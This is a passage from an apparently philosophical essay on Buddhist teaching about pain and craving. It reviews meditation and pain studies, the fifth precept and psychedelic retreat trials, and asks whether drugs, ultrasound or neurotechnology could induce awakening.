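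According to the old commentary, the better escape from pain is concentration and the stages of awakening. Since concentration is included, the absorption inducer might count as a legitimate escape for an hour, though the commentator was presumably thinking of someone who had trained in concentration.

This passage directly challenges Pearce, who wants bliss mainly as a way to end pain and distress. If the Buddha is right, Pearce has overlooked an alternative, which is to end distress by changing how people react to pain. Whether this is possible is partly a question for experiments.

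### How researchers divide pain

Pain researchers usually ask people to rate both the intensity of their pain, which is how strong it is, and its unpleasantness, which is how much it bothers them. A runner's legs may ache as strongly in the last mile of a race as a patient's legs do while she waits for test results, but the patient will probably find the ache much more unpleasant. The two ratings correspond to partly different brain areas. According to *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, a 2025 review, the sensory side of pain involves the somatosensory cortices and the back of the insula, and the emotional side involves the front of the insula and part of the cingulate cortex.

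The first dart is already a painful feeling in the Buddhist sense, so ratings of intensity and unpleasantness don't correspond to the first and second darts. A rating of unpleasantness has to cover both the painful tone of the burn and the distress about it. If someone's rating falls from 14 to 9 after years of meditation, we can't tell from the scale whether the painful feeling or the distress has lessened. A rating of zero would mean she had no painful feeling at all, and even arahants still have painful feelings. The experiments are therefore only a partial test of the teaching.

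### What experienced meditators report

Several studies have found that experienced meditators feel pain as strongly as other people but mind it less. *Altered anterior insula activation during anticipation and experience of painful stimuli* (Lutz and colleagues, 2013) compared novices with experts who had each practised for over 10,000 hours. Each group had 14 people, according to *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, and the researchers heated their left wrists to as much as 49°C. Both groups rated the pain equally intense, but the experts found it less unpleasant.

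The experts were paying attention to the heat. Brain areas that respond to whatever is most important at the moment were less active in them than in the novices just before the pain, but more active during it. Lutz told the Center for Healthy Minds that the higher activity made the pain seem more vivid to the experts, even though it bothered them less.

According to the 2025 review, Zorn and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in 27 Tibetan Buddhist practitioners who had meditated for an average of 41,357 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. In the group's follow-up analysis, described in *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain*, the best predictor of lower unpleasantness was a high score for cognitive defusion, the ability to see a thought such as "I can't bear this" as a passing mental event. People who catastrophized less about pain also found it less unpleasant. Neither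 score predicted how intense the pain was. This is some of the better evidence for the second dart, because it connects lower unpleasantness with less of the inner protest that the Buddha described.

Distraction doesn't seem to explain the results either. In *Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices* (2010), long-term meditators who observed heat openly and without judging it found it less unpleasant than novices did, but no less intense. There was no significant effect when the meditators concentrated on a cross away from the heat.

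Other experienced meditators seem to feel less pain as well as minding it less. In Grant and Rainville (2009), 13 Zen practitioners called heat moderately painful at 49.9°C on average, compared with 48.2°C for 13 people who didn't meditate. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* describes later brain scans of an overlapping group. In the practitioners, areas that process the sensation of pain were less closely linked to areas that appraise it, and the practitioners with the weakest links could tolerate the most pain.

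### Is it the training?

All these comparisons are weakened by the fact that the meditators chose to meditate. Someone who can't put up with a sore knee is unlikely to finish a three-month retreat, so the people who reach 10,000 hours of meditation may have tolerated pain unusually well from the start.

Gard and colleagues (2012) partly avoided this problem by comparing people with themselves. According to *Study: Mindfulness reduces suffering associated with pain*, in the magazine Mindful, 17 experienced meditators and 17 other people received mildly painful shocks on the left forearm, both while being mindful and with their everyday attitude. The meditators found the shocks 22% less unpleasant when they were mindful, and the others showed no such change. Natural toughness can't explain a difference between two conditions in the same person, but expectation might, since the meditators knew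 when they were being mindful and presumably believed in a practice they had spent years on.

Randomly assigning people to training can deal with both problems. Wielgosz and colleagues did this in *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training*. They assigned healthy beginners to an eight-week mindfulness course, a health course of the same length, or a waiting list. The health course had equally expert teachers and a supportive group but didn't teach mindfulness. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone rated painful heat on the wrist from 0 to 20.

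| Group | People | Change in intensity | Change in unpleasantness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mindfulness course | 28 | −0.46 | −0.97 |
| Health course | 32 | −0.59 | −1.20 |
| Waiting list | 31 | 0.00 | +0.06 |

The mindfulness course did no better than the health course on either rating. According to the abstract, both courses reduced unpleasantness significantly compared with waiting, but in the detailed results only the health course did. The mindfulness course had one distinctive effect, a reduced response in a brain pattern that tracks the sensory side of pain, but this only just reached significance.

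The same researchers also tested 30 long-term meditators, who rated the heat 1.56 points less intense than beginners did and 3.58 points less unpleasant. That is a much bigger difference than either course produced. Years of practice may explain it, or these people may have been different before they began. Those who had spent more hours on retreat reported less intense pain, but those who had spent more hours on daily practice at home did not. Retreats may be better training, or people who cope well with pain may go on more of them.

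Fadel Zeidan's group got a more encouraging result from only four 20-minute sessions. *Pain, mindfulness, and placebo* describes how the researchers divided 75 people who had never meditated into four groups. One group learned mindfulness, one learned a sham meditation they believed was real, one got a cream they believed was an anaesthetic, and one listened to a book. In the group's 2015 results, the unpleasantness of pain fell by 44% with mindfulness, 24% with the sham and 13% with the cream. Its intensity fell by 27%, 9% and 11%, respectively.

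So belief in a treatment doesn't explain the whole effect, at least in beginners who are meditating at the time. But the large fall in intensity doesn't fit the discourse especially well, since the Buddha said only that the second dart would stop.

### Asking about aversion directly

In *The Two Arrows of Pain*, Nicolardi, Simione and colleagues (2022) asked meditators to rate pain, aversion and identification (the sense of being personally involved in the pain) separately. They conclude that sensory and mental factors produce pain jointly, and that identification influences how much pain a person feels. If so, the second arrow, the reaction to pain, makes the first one worse as well as adding to it. But it is hard to establish causation from ratings the same person gives one after another.

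Kolev, Malinowski and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Differential Effects of Meditation States on Neural Pain Processing*. The experts were 19 monks and nuns in the Thai Forest tradition, who had lived in a monastery for 18 years on average. The 15 novices had at most 250 hours of meditation experience. The researchers gave each person brief electric shocks on the hand, adjusted to feel moderately painful, during rest and three kinds of meditation. The novices reported less pain, aversion and identification during loving-kindness meditation than at rest. The monks' and nuns' reports did not differ significantly across the four conditions.

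A sceptic could say that meditation did nothing for the experts, or that 19 people are too few to reveal a small effect. A Buddhist could argue instead that a nun who has stopped resenting pain won't start again when she is told to relax. That would fit the teaching, because the disciple in the discourse is supposed to have changed permanently.

### From a hot wrist to grief

The heat in these experiments lasted a few seconds, and the volunteers knew it wouldn't injure them. The Buddha's claim covered a whole life, including ageing, death and sorrow.

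Grief is the hardest case. A burn causes obvious bodily pain, but when a man's daughter dies, nothing has touched his body. If bodily pain is the first dart and mental pain the second, then his grief seems to be entirely the second dart, and a fully trained disciple in his place would not grieve at all. Many people who would gladly mind a burn less would not want to be free of grief for their child. None of these experiments shows that meditation can eliminate such grief, and lower ratings of pain from heat on the wrist are poor evidence either way.

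### Not minding pain without meditating

Patients on morphine sometimes say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, have a similar experience without any drug. In 1988, the neurologists Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda described six such patients, all with damage to the insula. They could feel painful stimuli anywhere on the body, but they didn't pull away or get upset. Their indifference came from an injury rather than from any apparent insight into impermanence.

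The six patients are a poor model for an arahant, because they failed to react to threatening gestures as well as to pain and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. The Buddha looked after his body. In one discourse his back aches, so he asks Ānanda to take over the teaching and lies down. The woman with the craving remover is more like him than like the patients, because she still sees a good reason to run cold water over a burn.

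Asymbolia may also remove the painful feeling itself, not just the reaction to it. The philosopher Nikola Grahek argues in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* that these patients' pain is no longer unpleasant at all. If he is right, their sensations are neutral rather than painful in the Buddhist sense, and both darts are absent.

A hedonist might say that a feeling that doesn't bother you at all isn't unpleasant, so an arahant with a toothache either minds it a little or isn't in pain. A Buddhist could answer with the example of someone who swims in the sea in January. The cold is unpleasant from start to finish, but she doesn't resent it or wish it would stop. I doubt a rating scale could settle the disagreement, because the hedonist will say she does mind the cold but thinks the swim is worth it.

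Laboratory results on drugs don't all match patients' accounts of morphine. Gracely, Dubner and McGrath found in 1979 that fentanyl, another opioid, made tooth pain less intense but no less unpleasant, the opposite of what the patients describe. A year earlier, they had found that the tranquillizer diazepam (Valium) made electric shocks less unpleasant but no less intense. Lutz found the same pattern in his expert meditators, so the effects of diazepam and 10,000 hours of meditation can look much the same on these two scales.

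The obvious differences are that diazepam wears off and that someone who relies on it may come to crave it, like the man with the whisky. These objections wouldn't apply to a permanent treatment that caused no craving. Whether such a treatment could amount to awakening is a separate question.

Pearce can't say that people must feel more pleasure to suffer less, because by his own standard a woman who minds her backache less is better off, even if she feels no more pleasure than before. He can still ask why anyone should settle for removing only the second dart when an engineer might remove both. The Buddha had no way to spare a living person the first dart, and nothing in the discourse suggests he would have objected to relieving physical pain.

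## Drugs, the fifth precept and the dispute over psychedelics

The Buddha did not object to medicine, but he asked his lay followers to give up alcohol. The fifth precept, which follows those against killing, stealing, sexual misconduct and lying, concerns alcohol, and many Buddhists extend it to other drugs. Its wording does not settle whether a Buddhist may take a pill for bliss, because it leaves open what exactly is wrong with being drunk.

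### What the precept forbids

A person who takes the fifth precept promises, in Pali, to abstain from *surāmeraya-majja-pamādaṭṭhānā*. *Surā* and *meraya* are kinds of alcoholic drink, *majja* means an intoxicating drink, *pamāda* means heedlessness, and *ṭhāna* means a basis. The promise is therefore roughly to avoid strong drink that is a basis for heedlessness.

The fifth precept can be read as banning all intoxicants, because they cause heedlessness, or as banning only those that cause heedlessness. In English a comma could mark the difference, but the Pali has none. Bodhi, in Access to Insight's *A Discipline of Sobriety*, takes the first reading and insists that the precept requires total abstinence, so a single glass of wine breaks it. Jayarava (2010), in *The Fifth Precept*, translates the phrase as "intoxicating drinks and negligent states of intoxication", which makes heedless intoxication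 a second thing to avoid. 84000 notes that the whole phrase could even mean a "drinking binge", in which case a single glass of wine would not break the precept.

*Avoiding pamāda* points out that the precept, taken literally, names only kinds of alcohol. Anyone who applies it to LSD has to argue that LSD resembles alcohol in the way that matters, most obviously by making people heedless. Evidence about the drug's effects could support or refute that claim. One literal interpretation has the odd result that eating a psychedelic mushroom breaks the precept but injecting heroin does not, because it covers drugs that are swallowed but not those that are smoked or injected.

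### The monk who fought a serpent

Monks have their own rule against alcohol, and a monk who breaks it must confess. In the rule's origin story, the monk Sāgata used his psychic powers to defeat a fierce serpent. According to Wisdom Library's *The Bhikkhus Rules*, the grateful townspeople wanted to give him something, and some mischievous monks suggested alcohol. People at every house on his alms round offered him a drink, and he collapsed at the town gate.

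His companions carried him back to the monastery, where he turned in his sleep until his feet pointed at the Buddha, a serious discourtesy. In Wisdom Library's *Vinaya Pitaka (1)*, the Buddha asks the monks whether Sāgata used to be respectful, whether he is respectful now, and whether he could fight the serpent in his present state, and then lays down the rule.

According to Ancient Buddhist Texts' *39. Ven. Sāgata*, Sāgata had already mastered the four absorptions and the four formless attainments, yet after a morning's drinking he could not control where he put his feet. The Buddha made the rule against drinking because Sāgata had lost his self-control and good manners. The story does not suggest that he had enjoyed himself too much.

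### How teachers extend it

Theravāda teachers usually extend the monks' rule against alcohol to drugs. *Six*, a chapter of Thanissaro's handbook of monastic discipline, considers this reasonable for narcotics and hallucinogens because the scriptures criticize alcohol for destroying a person's sense of shame and weakening their discernment. *the 92 pācittiyas (6)* goes further and forbids monks any substance likely to alter "the ordinary structure of the mind", including by "artificial ecstasy". That would rule out a bliss pill even if it left them clear-headed. But the same passage includes medicines in its examples, so a strict reading might also forbid antidepressants for a depressed monk.

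Zen teachers have often included drugs in the precept itself. The American teacher Robert Aitken phrased it as not giving or taking drugs. The Vietnamese Zen master Thich Nhat Hanh broadened it to cover anything toxic that people consume, including some websites and television programmes. This makes sense if the concern is a person's state of mind, since hours of television can make someone as heedless as drinking can.

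In Tibetan Buddhism, some tantric rituals include a little alcohol. In the American Buddhist magazine Tricycle, Lama Palden, a Western teacher in this tradition, allows lay people an occasional glass of wine. She doesn't regard occasional drug use for "transformational work" as an obstacle to awakening, but says people who try it need honest discernment and advice so that they don't fool themselves. Teachers are at risk too. Chögyam Trungpa, who taught Tibetan Buddhism to thousands of Americans, drank heavily and died in his forties.

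### A door, a glimpse or a breach

Psychedelics are drugs such as LSD, DMT and psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) that strongly alter perception and the sense of self. They are a harder case than alcohol because many Western Buddhists credit them with starting their practice. About 1,450 people replied to Tricycle's 1996 reader poll. Over 80% had taken psychedelics, and about 40% said the drugs had sparked their interest in Buddhism. Readers who had taken psychedelics were probably more likely to reply.

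The anthology *Zig Zag Zen* (2002), edited by Allan Badiner and Alex Grey, collects the memories and arguments of that generation. In an interview there, Jack Kornfield, who helped bring insight meditation from Southeast Asia to America, says that most American Buddhist teachers had taken psychedelics before they began to practise or soon afterwards. He interprets the precept as a warning against intoxication to the point of heedlessness, which leaves room for careful use.

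For his book *Altered States* (2016), the religion scholar Douglas Osto interviewed American Buddhists about their drug use. Some had stopped taking psychedelics, often because of the fifth precept, while others continued to use them alongside meditation. Many of those who stopped don't regret having started. Alan Watts, who popularized Zen in the West, advised people to stop once they had learned what they needed from the drugs.

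On this view, the drug gives a real glimpse of what practice leads to, but the glimpse passes, and taking more of the drug won't make it last. About 70% of the Tricycle readers agreed with something like this. It is also the easiest position for a former user to hold, because it lets him value both his earlier drug use and his current practice.

Opponents say that these drugs break the precept and teach people to want special experiences. Brad Warner, an American Zen teacher who rejects psychedelics, has compared shortcuts to awakening to taking a helicopter to the top of a mountain. The passenger sees the view but hasn't become a climber. A defender could answer that some people take up Buddhist practice after using psychedelics.

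The psychiatrist Rick Strassman had practised Zen for two decades when he gave DMT to volunteers in New Mexico in the early 1990s. By his account, many monks in his order had told him that psychedelics gave them their first glimpse of the path, but the order's leaders condemned his research when he wrote about psychedelics and Buddhism in Tricycle.

There is some evidence that psychedelic use and meditation go together. *Can psychedelic use benefit meditation practice?* cites a survey of 2,822 people in which psychedelic users did more mindfulness meditation, and a later study of 9,732 people that confirmed the link. These findings don't show which came first, or whether curious people simply try both. Psychedelic use can also lead to religious changes. *Navigating groundlessness* reports interviews with 26 people who were badly shaken by psychedelics. One of them, an atheist dominatrix,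 took vows as a Buddhist nun. Another, who had been considering becoming a rabbi, became a pagan.

### Psychedelics on retreat

The best-controlled evidence comes from two Swiss trials. In the first, reported in *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* (Smigielski, Kometer and colleagues, 2019), 39 experienced Buddhist meditators attended silent five-day retreats under a Zen teacher. On the fourth morning, 20 took a capsule containing about 22 mg of psilocybin and 19 took a placebo, and all of them then continued meditating.

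Nineteen of the 20 people on psilocybin and three of the 19 on placebo had what the researchers counted as a strong mystical experience, meaning they scored at least 60% of the maximum on a questionnaire about things like unity, timelessness and the loss of self. Anxiety was very low in both groups. Four months later, the psilocybin group reported an average change in their attitudes and behaviour of 0.75 on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with 0.19 for the placebo group. Friends and relatives noticed a similar but weaker pattern.

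Two of the weaker results matter most for Buddhism. Concern for other people seemed to rise and concern with worldly success seemed to fall, but neither difference was clear enough to rule out chance. The gains in self-acceptance, a sense of purpose, and appreciation of life and death were clearer, but nobody measured craving.

In *Meditating on psychedelics*, Meling, Egger and colleagues (2024) tested another drug, DMT, with 40 meditators who had practised for about 2,400 hours on average. Half took it during a three-day retreat at a Zen centre, along with harmine to stop the body from breaking it down too quickly. In the table, "non-dual awareness" means the sense that the division between oneself and the world has gone.

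| Measure | Placebo | DMT and harmine | Clear difference between groups? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mystical experience, day of the drug | 1.71 | 3.23 | Yes |
| Non-dual awareness, day of the drug | 4.00 | 6.98 | Yes |
| Mindfulness, day of the drug | 39.50 | 39.40 | No |
| Self-compassion, one week after the retreat | 62.74 | 64.00 | No |
| Compassion for others, one week after the retreat | 63.11 | 67.38 | No |

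The mindfulness scores support the view that these drugs needn't make people heedless. Meditators on DMT reported feeling as mindful as those on placebo, though people on drugs can be poor judges of their own clarity of mind. The compassion scores are less encouraging. Meling and colleagues warn of "wisdom without compassion", in which a person has grand insights and stops caring about everyday life.

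Blinding did not work very well in either trial. In the second, 82.5% of the meditators correctly guessed which treatment they had received. They had expected more from DMT than from placebo, and those on placebo were more disappointed. A month later, 45% of the DMT group put the retreat among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives, and nobody in the placebo group did. Some of that difference could be due to the participants' guesses, expectations and disappointment.

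The questionnaires are also a problem. According to *Secular Mysticism*, the one that Meling and colleagues used goes back to a 1962 experiment in which Walter Pahnke gave psilocybin to Protestant divinity students. Its questions cover unity, sacredness and the transcendence of time and space. Early Buddhists had no special reason to equate any of these with liberation, and the Buddha warned that meditators draw false conclusions about the universe from such experiences. The questions about psychological insight don't measure Buddhist insight either, since someone can learn a lot about her relationship with her mother without understanding impermanence.

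Researchers have begun to compare psychedelics and meditation more directly. Bryant-Scott (2025), in *5-MeO, Samadhi, and Acceleration*, writes that advanced meditators he knows find 5-MeO-DMT, a relative of DMT, much closer to deep meditation than other psychedelics. *Neural effects and phenomenology of nondual meditation and 5-MeO-DMT* is a case study of one Tibetan-tradition lama who meditated, took a placebo and took two different doses of the drug. But a close resemblance between the experiences wouldn't show that they affect a person's life in the same way.

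### Psilocybin for the clergy

For *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (2025), Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues gave psilocybin to religious professionals who had never taken psychedelics. Most were Christian or Jewish; according to Nautilus (2025), one was a Zen roshi. The researchers offered everyone two sessions about a month apart, and compared 13 people who had them immediately with 16 who had to wait. Six months after screening, those who had taken psilocybin reported greater improvements in their religious practice and their effectiveness as leaders than those still waiting.

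Twenty-four people completed both sessions. Sixteen months after the second, 96% rated at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, and 42% called one the most profound. Not everyone found the sessions pleasant, and WYSO (2025) reports that one rabbi encountered a dark, perplexing void.

These figures are striking, but the study can't carry much weight. There was no placebo, so everyone knew who had taken the drug. People who volunteer for such a study probably hope for something from it. And Johns Hopkins, one of the two universities involved, found serious ethical failings when its review board audited its part of the study:

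- Two people whom the board had not approved took a direct part in the research, and one of them was also a funder.
- Another funder led the analysis of what participants said about their experiences, and the team had not told the board that he was funding the study.
- The team did not properly disclose or manage these conflicts of interest.

The published article includes these findings. It also discloses that Robert Jesse, who helped to design the study and write it up, advises one of the funds that paid for it. That fund succeeded an organization he convened to make "direct experience of the sacred more available to more people". People with a stake in a spiritual result therefore helped to produce one, though this does not prove that the clergy's reports were false.

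### A comforting illusion?

Even if psychedelics improve people's lives, they might do so by giving them false beliefs. A dying woman might take psilocybin, feel certain that the universe is love and that death is not the end, and stop being afraid. In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), the philosopher Chris Letheby asks whether the drugs work by supplying comforting illusions like these. He thinks the natural world is probably all there is, which would make her new beliefs false.

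He answers that the benefit comes mainly from a change in her self-model, the brain's running picture of who she is and what matters to her. She doesn't normally notice this picture, because she sees everything through it. A psychedelic loosens it for a few hours. A man who has always thought of himself as a smoker and a failure may discover that this is only one way of representing himself. He has then learned something true that is compatible with atheism.

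If the benefit comes from illusion, people whose beliefs about the universe stay the same should benefit little, whereas if Letheby is right, the benefit should depend on how far the sense of self loosened. The results of the Zen retreat give him some support, because the loss of ego boundaries predicted how much people's attitudes changed overall. But a sense of sacredness predicted their appreciation of life, and with 39 people and many possible predictors, either result could be due to chance.

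*Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* is more troubling for Letheby. Ayahuasca is an Amazonian drink that contains DMT. The brain normally reacts to a mismatch between what it expects and what it gets, but suppresses this reaction when the mismatch links death with oneself. The reaction appears in long-term meditators but remains suppressed in long-term ayahuasca users, as if they still associated death only with other people. The researchers suggest that temporarily losing the sense of self may give users "evidence" that some version of the self survives death.

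A single brain response is weak evidence about how anyone understands death, and people who choose ayahuasca may have differed from meditators beforehand. If the result holds up, it should worry Buddhists more than it worries Letheby, because a person who comes back from the loss of self believing that her true self is immortal has concluded almost the opposite of what the Buddha taught.

### What would be wrong with a perfect drug?

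Suppose a chemist invents a drug that does the body no harm, leaves the mind clear and never wears off. The objection that drugs cause heedlessness would not apply to it. A Buddhist who follows Bodhi in requiring total abstinence from intoxicants could still allow this drug, because it doesn't intoxicate. Only a ban on all mind-altering substances would rule it out, and that ban would also cover the tea Zen monks drink to stay awake, which hardly anyone thinks breaks the precept.

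A psychedelic's effects are impermanent, but so is meditative absorption, however a monk reaches it, so the objection that the drug gives only a passing glimpse is no reason to prefer meditation to the drug.

A drug that produces permanent bliss doesn't solve the problem of attachment, because its user, like the man with the raised baseline, can still cling to that bliss. If the drug removes craving instead, this objection no longer applies, and the dispute is then about whether awakening can come from outside at all.

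The strongest remaining objection is that the drug comes without ethical training. Tricycle's *The Fifth Precept* explains that the precept exists to help people keep the other four. But a clear-headed person can still lie, and more convincingly than a drunk one, and nothing in the drug's description implies that it would stop him. The retreat trials don't show how it would affect someone without training, because their participants had meditated for years and took the drug in silence, under supervision. A person could take the drug and also do the training, which would satisfy a Buddhist who objected only to the lack of ethics.

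## Can awakening be induced, or must it be understood?

The case for engineering awakening rests on a lasting change in how a person reacts, not on bliss. An arahant, or fully awakened person, no longer resents a toothache or lies awake wanting her neighbour's house, and those reactions don't return. Such a change presumably involves a lasting change in her brain. Meditation produced that change, but her brain would work the same way if something else had produced it. A device that made the same changes should therefore have the same result.

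An analogy with language gives this argument some support. If a surgeon could implant French in a patient's brain, and the patient woke up arguing and making puns in French, it would be odd to call the patient's French an imitation.

A traditional Buddhist can deny that the mind depends on the brain in this way, since the formless gods have minds but no bodies. He would still have to admit that alcohol, which acts through the body, took away Sāgata's self-control even though he had mastered every absorption. The body clearly affects the mind, though it may be much easier to damage a mind physically than to liberate one.

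He might object instead that nibbāna is unconditioned, so no machine could cause it. Tempone-Wiltshire (2024), in *Seeking the Neural Correlates of Awakening*, points out that this argument would rule out meditation too. The *Milindapañha*, an old dialogue between a monk and a Greek king, contains the reply that a path can lead to nibbāna without producing it, just as a man can walk to the Himalayas but can't bring them to him. But if meditation can lead to something it doesn't create, perhaps surgery can too.

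### Hughes and the missing self

James Hughes is a bioethicist and former Buddhist monk who, according to Tricycle, describes himself as an "agnostic Buddhist". In *Using Neurotechnologies to Develop Virtues* (2012), he starts from the fact that people are not born equally capable of wisdom or kindness. If genes and brain chemistry explain part of the difference, drugs, implants and gene therapy might help people born less capable of either.

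Hughes rejects the common objection that virtue from a pill would be inauthentic, because Buddhists don't believe in an authentic self to which the medicated person could be untrue. He would judge the drug by whether she copes better with her life and makes spiritual progress. He compares someone who is compassionate only while taking a drug to a diabetic who depends on insulin. He says a drug that wears off could only supplement meditation, but permanent genetic changes or implanted devices may one day work faster and more reliably than religious practice.

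A later part of the essay, *Buddhism and Cognitive Enhancement*, predicts that people will use such technologies first as "training wheels" and later as their main means of changing themselves. It describes wisdom as a combination of intellectual analysis and a clear mind, and concludes that more intelligence would help.

Most of his evidence concerns ordinary traits such as conscientiousness, anxiety and intelligence. Twin studies suggest that these are partly heritable, but that doesn't show that a drug could produce insight. Intelligence and conscientiousness don't end craving either, since plenty of clever, hard-working people crave promotion. Later tests have also cast doubt on one of his examples, the theory that self-control uses up the brain's glucose.

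Hughes warns that the power to induce "states of blissful absorption" will bring a growing risk of addiction and stagnation. In its description of a talk he gave in 2015, IEET, the institute he directed, criticizes the transhumanist movement for failing to distinguish wireheading from technologies that strengthen virtue. Hughes would presumably refuse the pleasure implant and take a serious interest in the craving remover.

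A student of the Zen teacher Gudo Nishijima, replying to Hughes in Tricycle, asks who would decide what counts as enlightened behaviour, and what would happen when the device broke or the insurance ran out. At one retreat, another meditator praised the stick that some Zen temples use to rouse sleepy students. Nishijima said he thought it was "better to learn to wake up by yourself".

The worry about breakdowns doesn't apply to a single operation with permanent effects. The worry about who programs the device is more serious, because the patient would get whatever the programmer believed. But Nishijima's remark needs some defense, since a man whose alarm clock wakes him is just as awake as one who wakes on his own. The Zen writer has to resist that comparison by saying that Buddhist awakening consists in seeing something, which nobody else can do for you.

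### Ultrasound at the University of Arizona

The meditation teacher Shinzen Young and the neuroscientist Jay Sanguinetti have begun testing a device that aims ultrasound at the posterior cingulate cortex. This region belongs to the default mode network, a group of brain regions that are active when people daydream or think about themselves. Young told Tricycle that they were "democratizing enlightenment" but "not replacing enlightenment". He hopes the ultrasound will make it easier to learn concentration, clarity and equanimity. He thinks people are already all right underneath and only have to stop grasping, which makes switching something off seem a promising approach.

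Some experienced meditators told the pair that a session was like a week on retreat. Sanguinetti acknowledged that the meditators' previous training and the placebo effect might both have contributed.

*Transcranial focused ultrasound to the posterior cingulate cortex modulates default mode network* (Lord, Sanguinetti and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled trial with 30 healthy people whose average age was just under 20. Half received ultrasound in ten half-minute periods, alternately on and off, and the other half had an unplugged device against their heads. The participants didn't know which treatment they were getting, but the researchers did.

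| Result | Ultrasound | Unplugged device | Significant difference between groups? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connections within the default mode network | Weakened | No significant change | No |
| Average rise in mindfulness score | 9.2 | 5.1 | No |
| People who said their mental state had changed | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 | No |
| People who guessed they had received ultrasound | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 | Yes |

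The brain result is less convincing than it looks, because a direct comparison found no significant difference between the groups, even though the network's connections weakened significantly in only one of them. The part of the mindfulness questionnaire closest to Buddhist training is "decentering", the ability to stand back from one's thoughts and feelings. Decentering scores rose significantly even with the unplugged device.

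The participants also rated 21 unusual experiences. The ultrasound group scored higher on three: losing all sense of ego, a distorted sense of time, and seeing events from the past. With 21 comparisons, about one would be expected to reach statistical significance by chance. The groups did not differ significantly in "profound inner peace".

The researchers blame the small groups and the weak beam. In their test, a piece of skull from a cadaver cut the beam's intensity by about 92%. A stronger beam might do more, but even the participants who noticed an effect said it was gone about an hour later.

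It is also unclear whether quieting this network is the right aim. Lord and colleagues cite evidence that mindfulness training makes people better at controlling the network rather than simply making it less active, and suppressing it directly may not teach that control. Young's main goal, equanimity, also falls short of liberation, since the Buddha warned that a monk can cling to equanimity too.

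Two later papers from the same university concern depression. *Transcranial focused ultrasound targeting the default mode network* (Schachtner, Dahill-Fuchel and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 adults enrolled to see whether ultrasound could relieve their symptoms and repetitive negative thoughts. *The effect of non-invasive transcranial focused ultrasound for depression* (Schachtner, Dahill-Fuchel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 people who had up to 11 sessions and knew they were getting the real treatment. Neither study was designed to test meditation or awakening.

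### What would an engineer copy?

Even with a perfect beam, an engineer would need to know what awakening looks like in the brain. Davis and Vago (2013) answer the question in their title, *Can enlightenment be traced to specific neural correlates, cognition, or behavior?*, with "No" and then "a qualified Yes".

Some argue that awakening cannot be induced because Buddhists disagree about what enlightenment is. In the tradition of the Burmese teacher Mahasi Sayadaw, a meditator experiences the cessation of all phenomena and afterwards recognizes every thought and feeling as suffering. Some Tibetan schools hold that an enlightened mind sees all phenomena as beyond suffering. To satisfy both traditions, an engineer would have to give a patient contradictory convictions.

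Others have hoped to find a common core. According to Tempone-Wiltshire, a 1986 book by Brown, Wilber and Engler proposes a single sequence of stages for three Buddhist and Hindu traditions, but nobody has yet confirmed it empirically. The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes a proposed neuroscience of enlightenment in which an early task is to agree on what enlightenment consists of.

Davis and Vago's qualified yes applies to research within a single tradition. They describe two meditators who reported brief cessations in a scanner, with a signal change of over 50% at the very front of the brain. That is far larger than the roughly 1% changes in Hagerty's study of absorption, and the result needs repeating. Davis and Vago call it only a potential marker within one system of training, but they suggest that reliable markers of progress could one day serve as targets for treatment.

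So the disagreement among Buddhists need not stop the engineer. She could choose the early texts' account and try to remove greed, hatred and delusion. She would have trouble telling whether she had succeeded, but Buddhist teachers already have the same trouble with their students. According to Davis and Vago, they judge a student's report of awakening by how the student has practised, describes the experience and behaves afterwards.

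The philosopher Evan Thompson makes a deeper objection in *Why I Am Not a Buddhist* (2020), where he criticizes what he calls "neural Buddhism". This includes the belief that enlightenment "is a brain state or has unique neural signatures" (quoted in The Philosopher). Secular Buddhist Network's *Why Buddhism is NOT a science of the mind* retells his comparison with the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. A complete record of Ma's brain activity while he played Bach would show what years of practice had done to his brain, but we would learn nothing about Bach from it. In the same way, Thompson thinks we have to understand the ideas and social practices that give enlightenment its meaning before we can learn anything about it from a brain scan.

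This shows that an engineer couldn't recognize awakening from scans alone, not that she couldn't produce it. If she copied Ma's brain and hands exactly, the copy could presumably play the suite, even if she had never heard of Bach.

Thompson also holds that no brain state is in itself a state of love or awakening. A perfect counterfeit banknote isn't money, because whether something is money depends on who printed it. If awakening is like that, two people could be in identical brain states and only one be awakened. It is plausible that love depends on more than a person's current brain state, since a man whose brain first entered that state last night can't have loved his wife for forty years. The same is plausible for "awakened" as a title that a community gives to its members. It is less plausible for craving, because a woman who badly wants a second slice of cake wants it whatever her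 community calls her state.

Lion's Roar's *The Problem with Calling Buddhism a Science* summarizes another of Thompson's arguments. If enlightenment is a psychological state, it must have some specific content, but Buddhists disagree too much for anyone to identify it. This works against people who claim that all Buddhists seek the same state, but not against an engineer who follows one tradition's definition. Indian Philosophy Blog's *Why is Evan Thompson not a Buddhist?* (2020) similarly argues that his critique doesn't affect many modern forms of Buddhism.

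### Two women with the same brain

Suppose Mei has been a nun for thirty years and no longer craves anything. Clara has never meditated. A surgeon gives Clara a very thorough version of the craving remover, and overnight her brain becomes exactly like Mei's. Does Clara lack anything?

Taken literally, the example leaves Clara worse off in one way. Mei's brain stores Mei's memories, so Clara now remembers retreats she never attended and doesn't recognize her own sister, which means an operation meant to end delusion has left her deluded about her whole life. The surgeon can avoid this by leaving Clara's memories alone and copying only what keeps Mei from craving and lets her see experience as she does. Their brains are then no longer identical, but they are alike in the ways that seem to matter.

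Mei and Clara are both certain that no feeling lasts and that no feeling is a self. Mei is certain because she has watched her own experience for thirty years, whereas Clara's certainty comes from an operation, and a different surgeon could have made her equally certain that she had an immortal soul. A man who reads the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't know what time it is, even though he is right. In the same way, Clara seems not to know what Mei knows, even though she believes the same thing.

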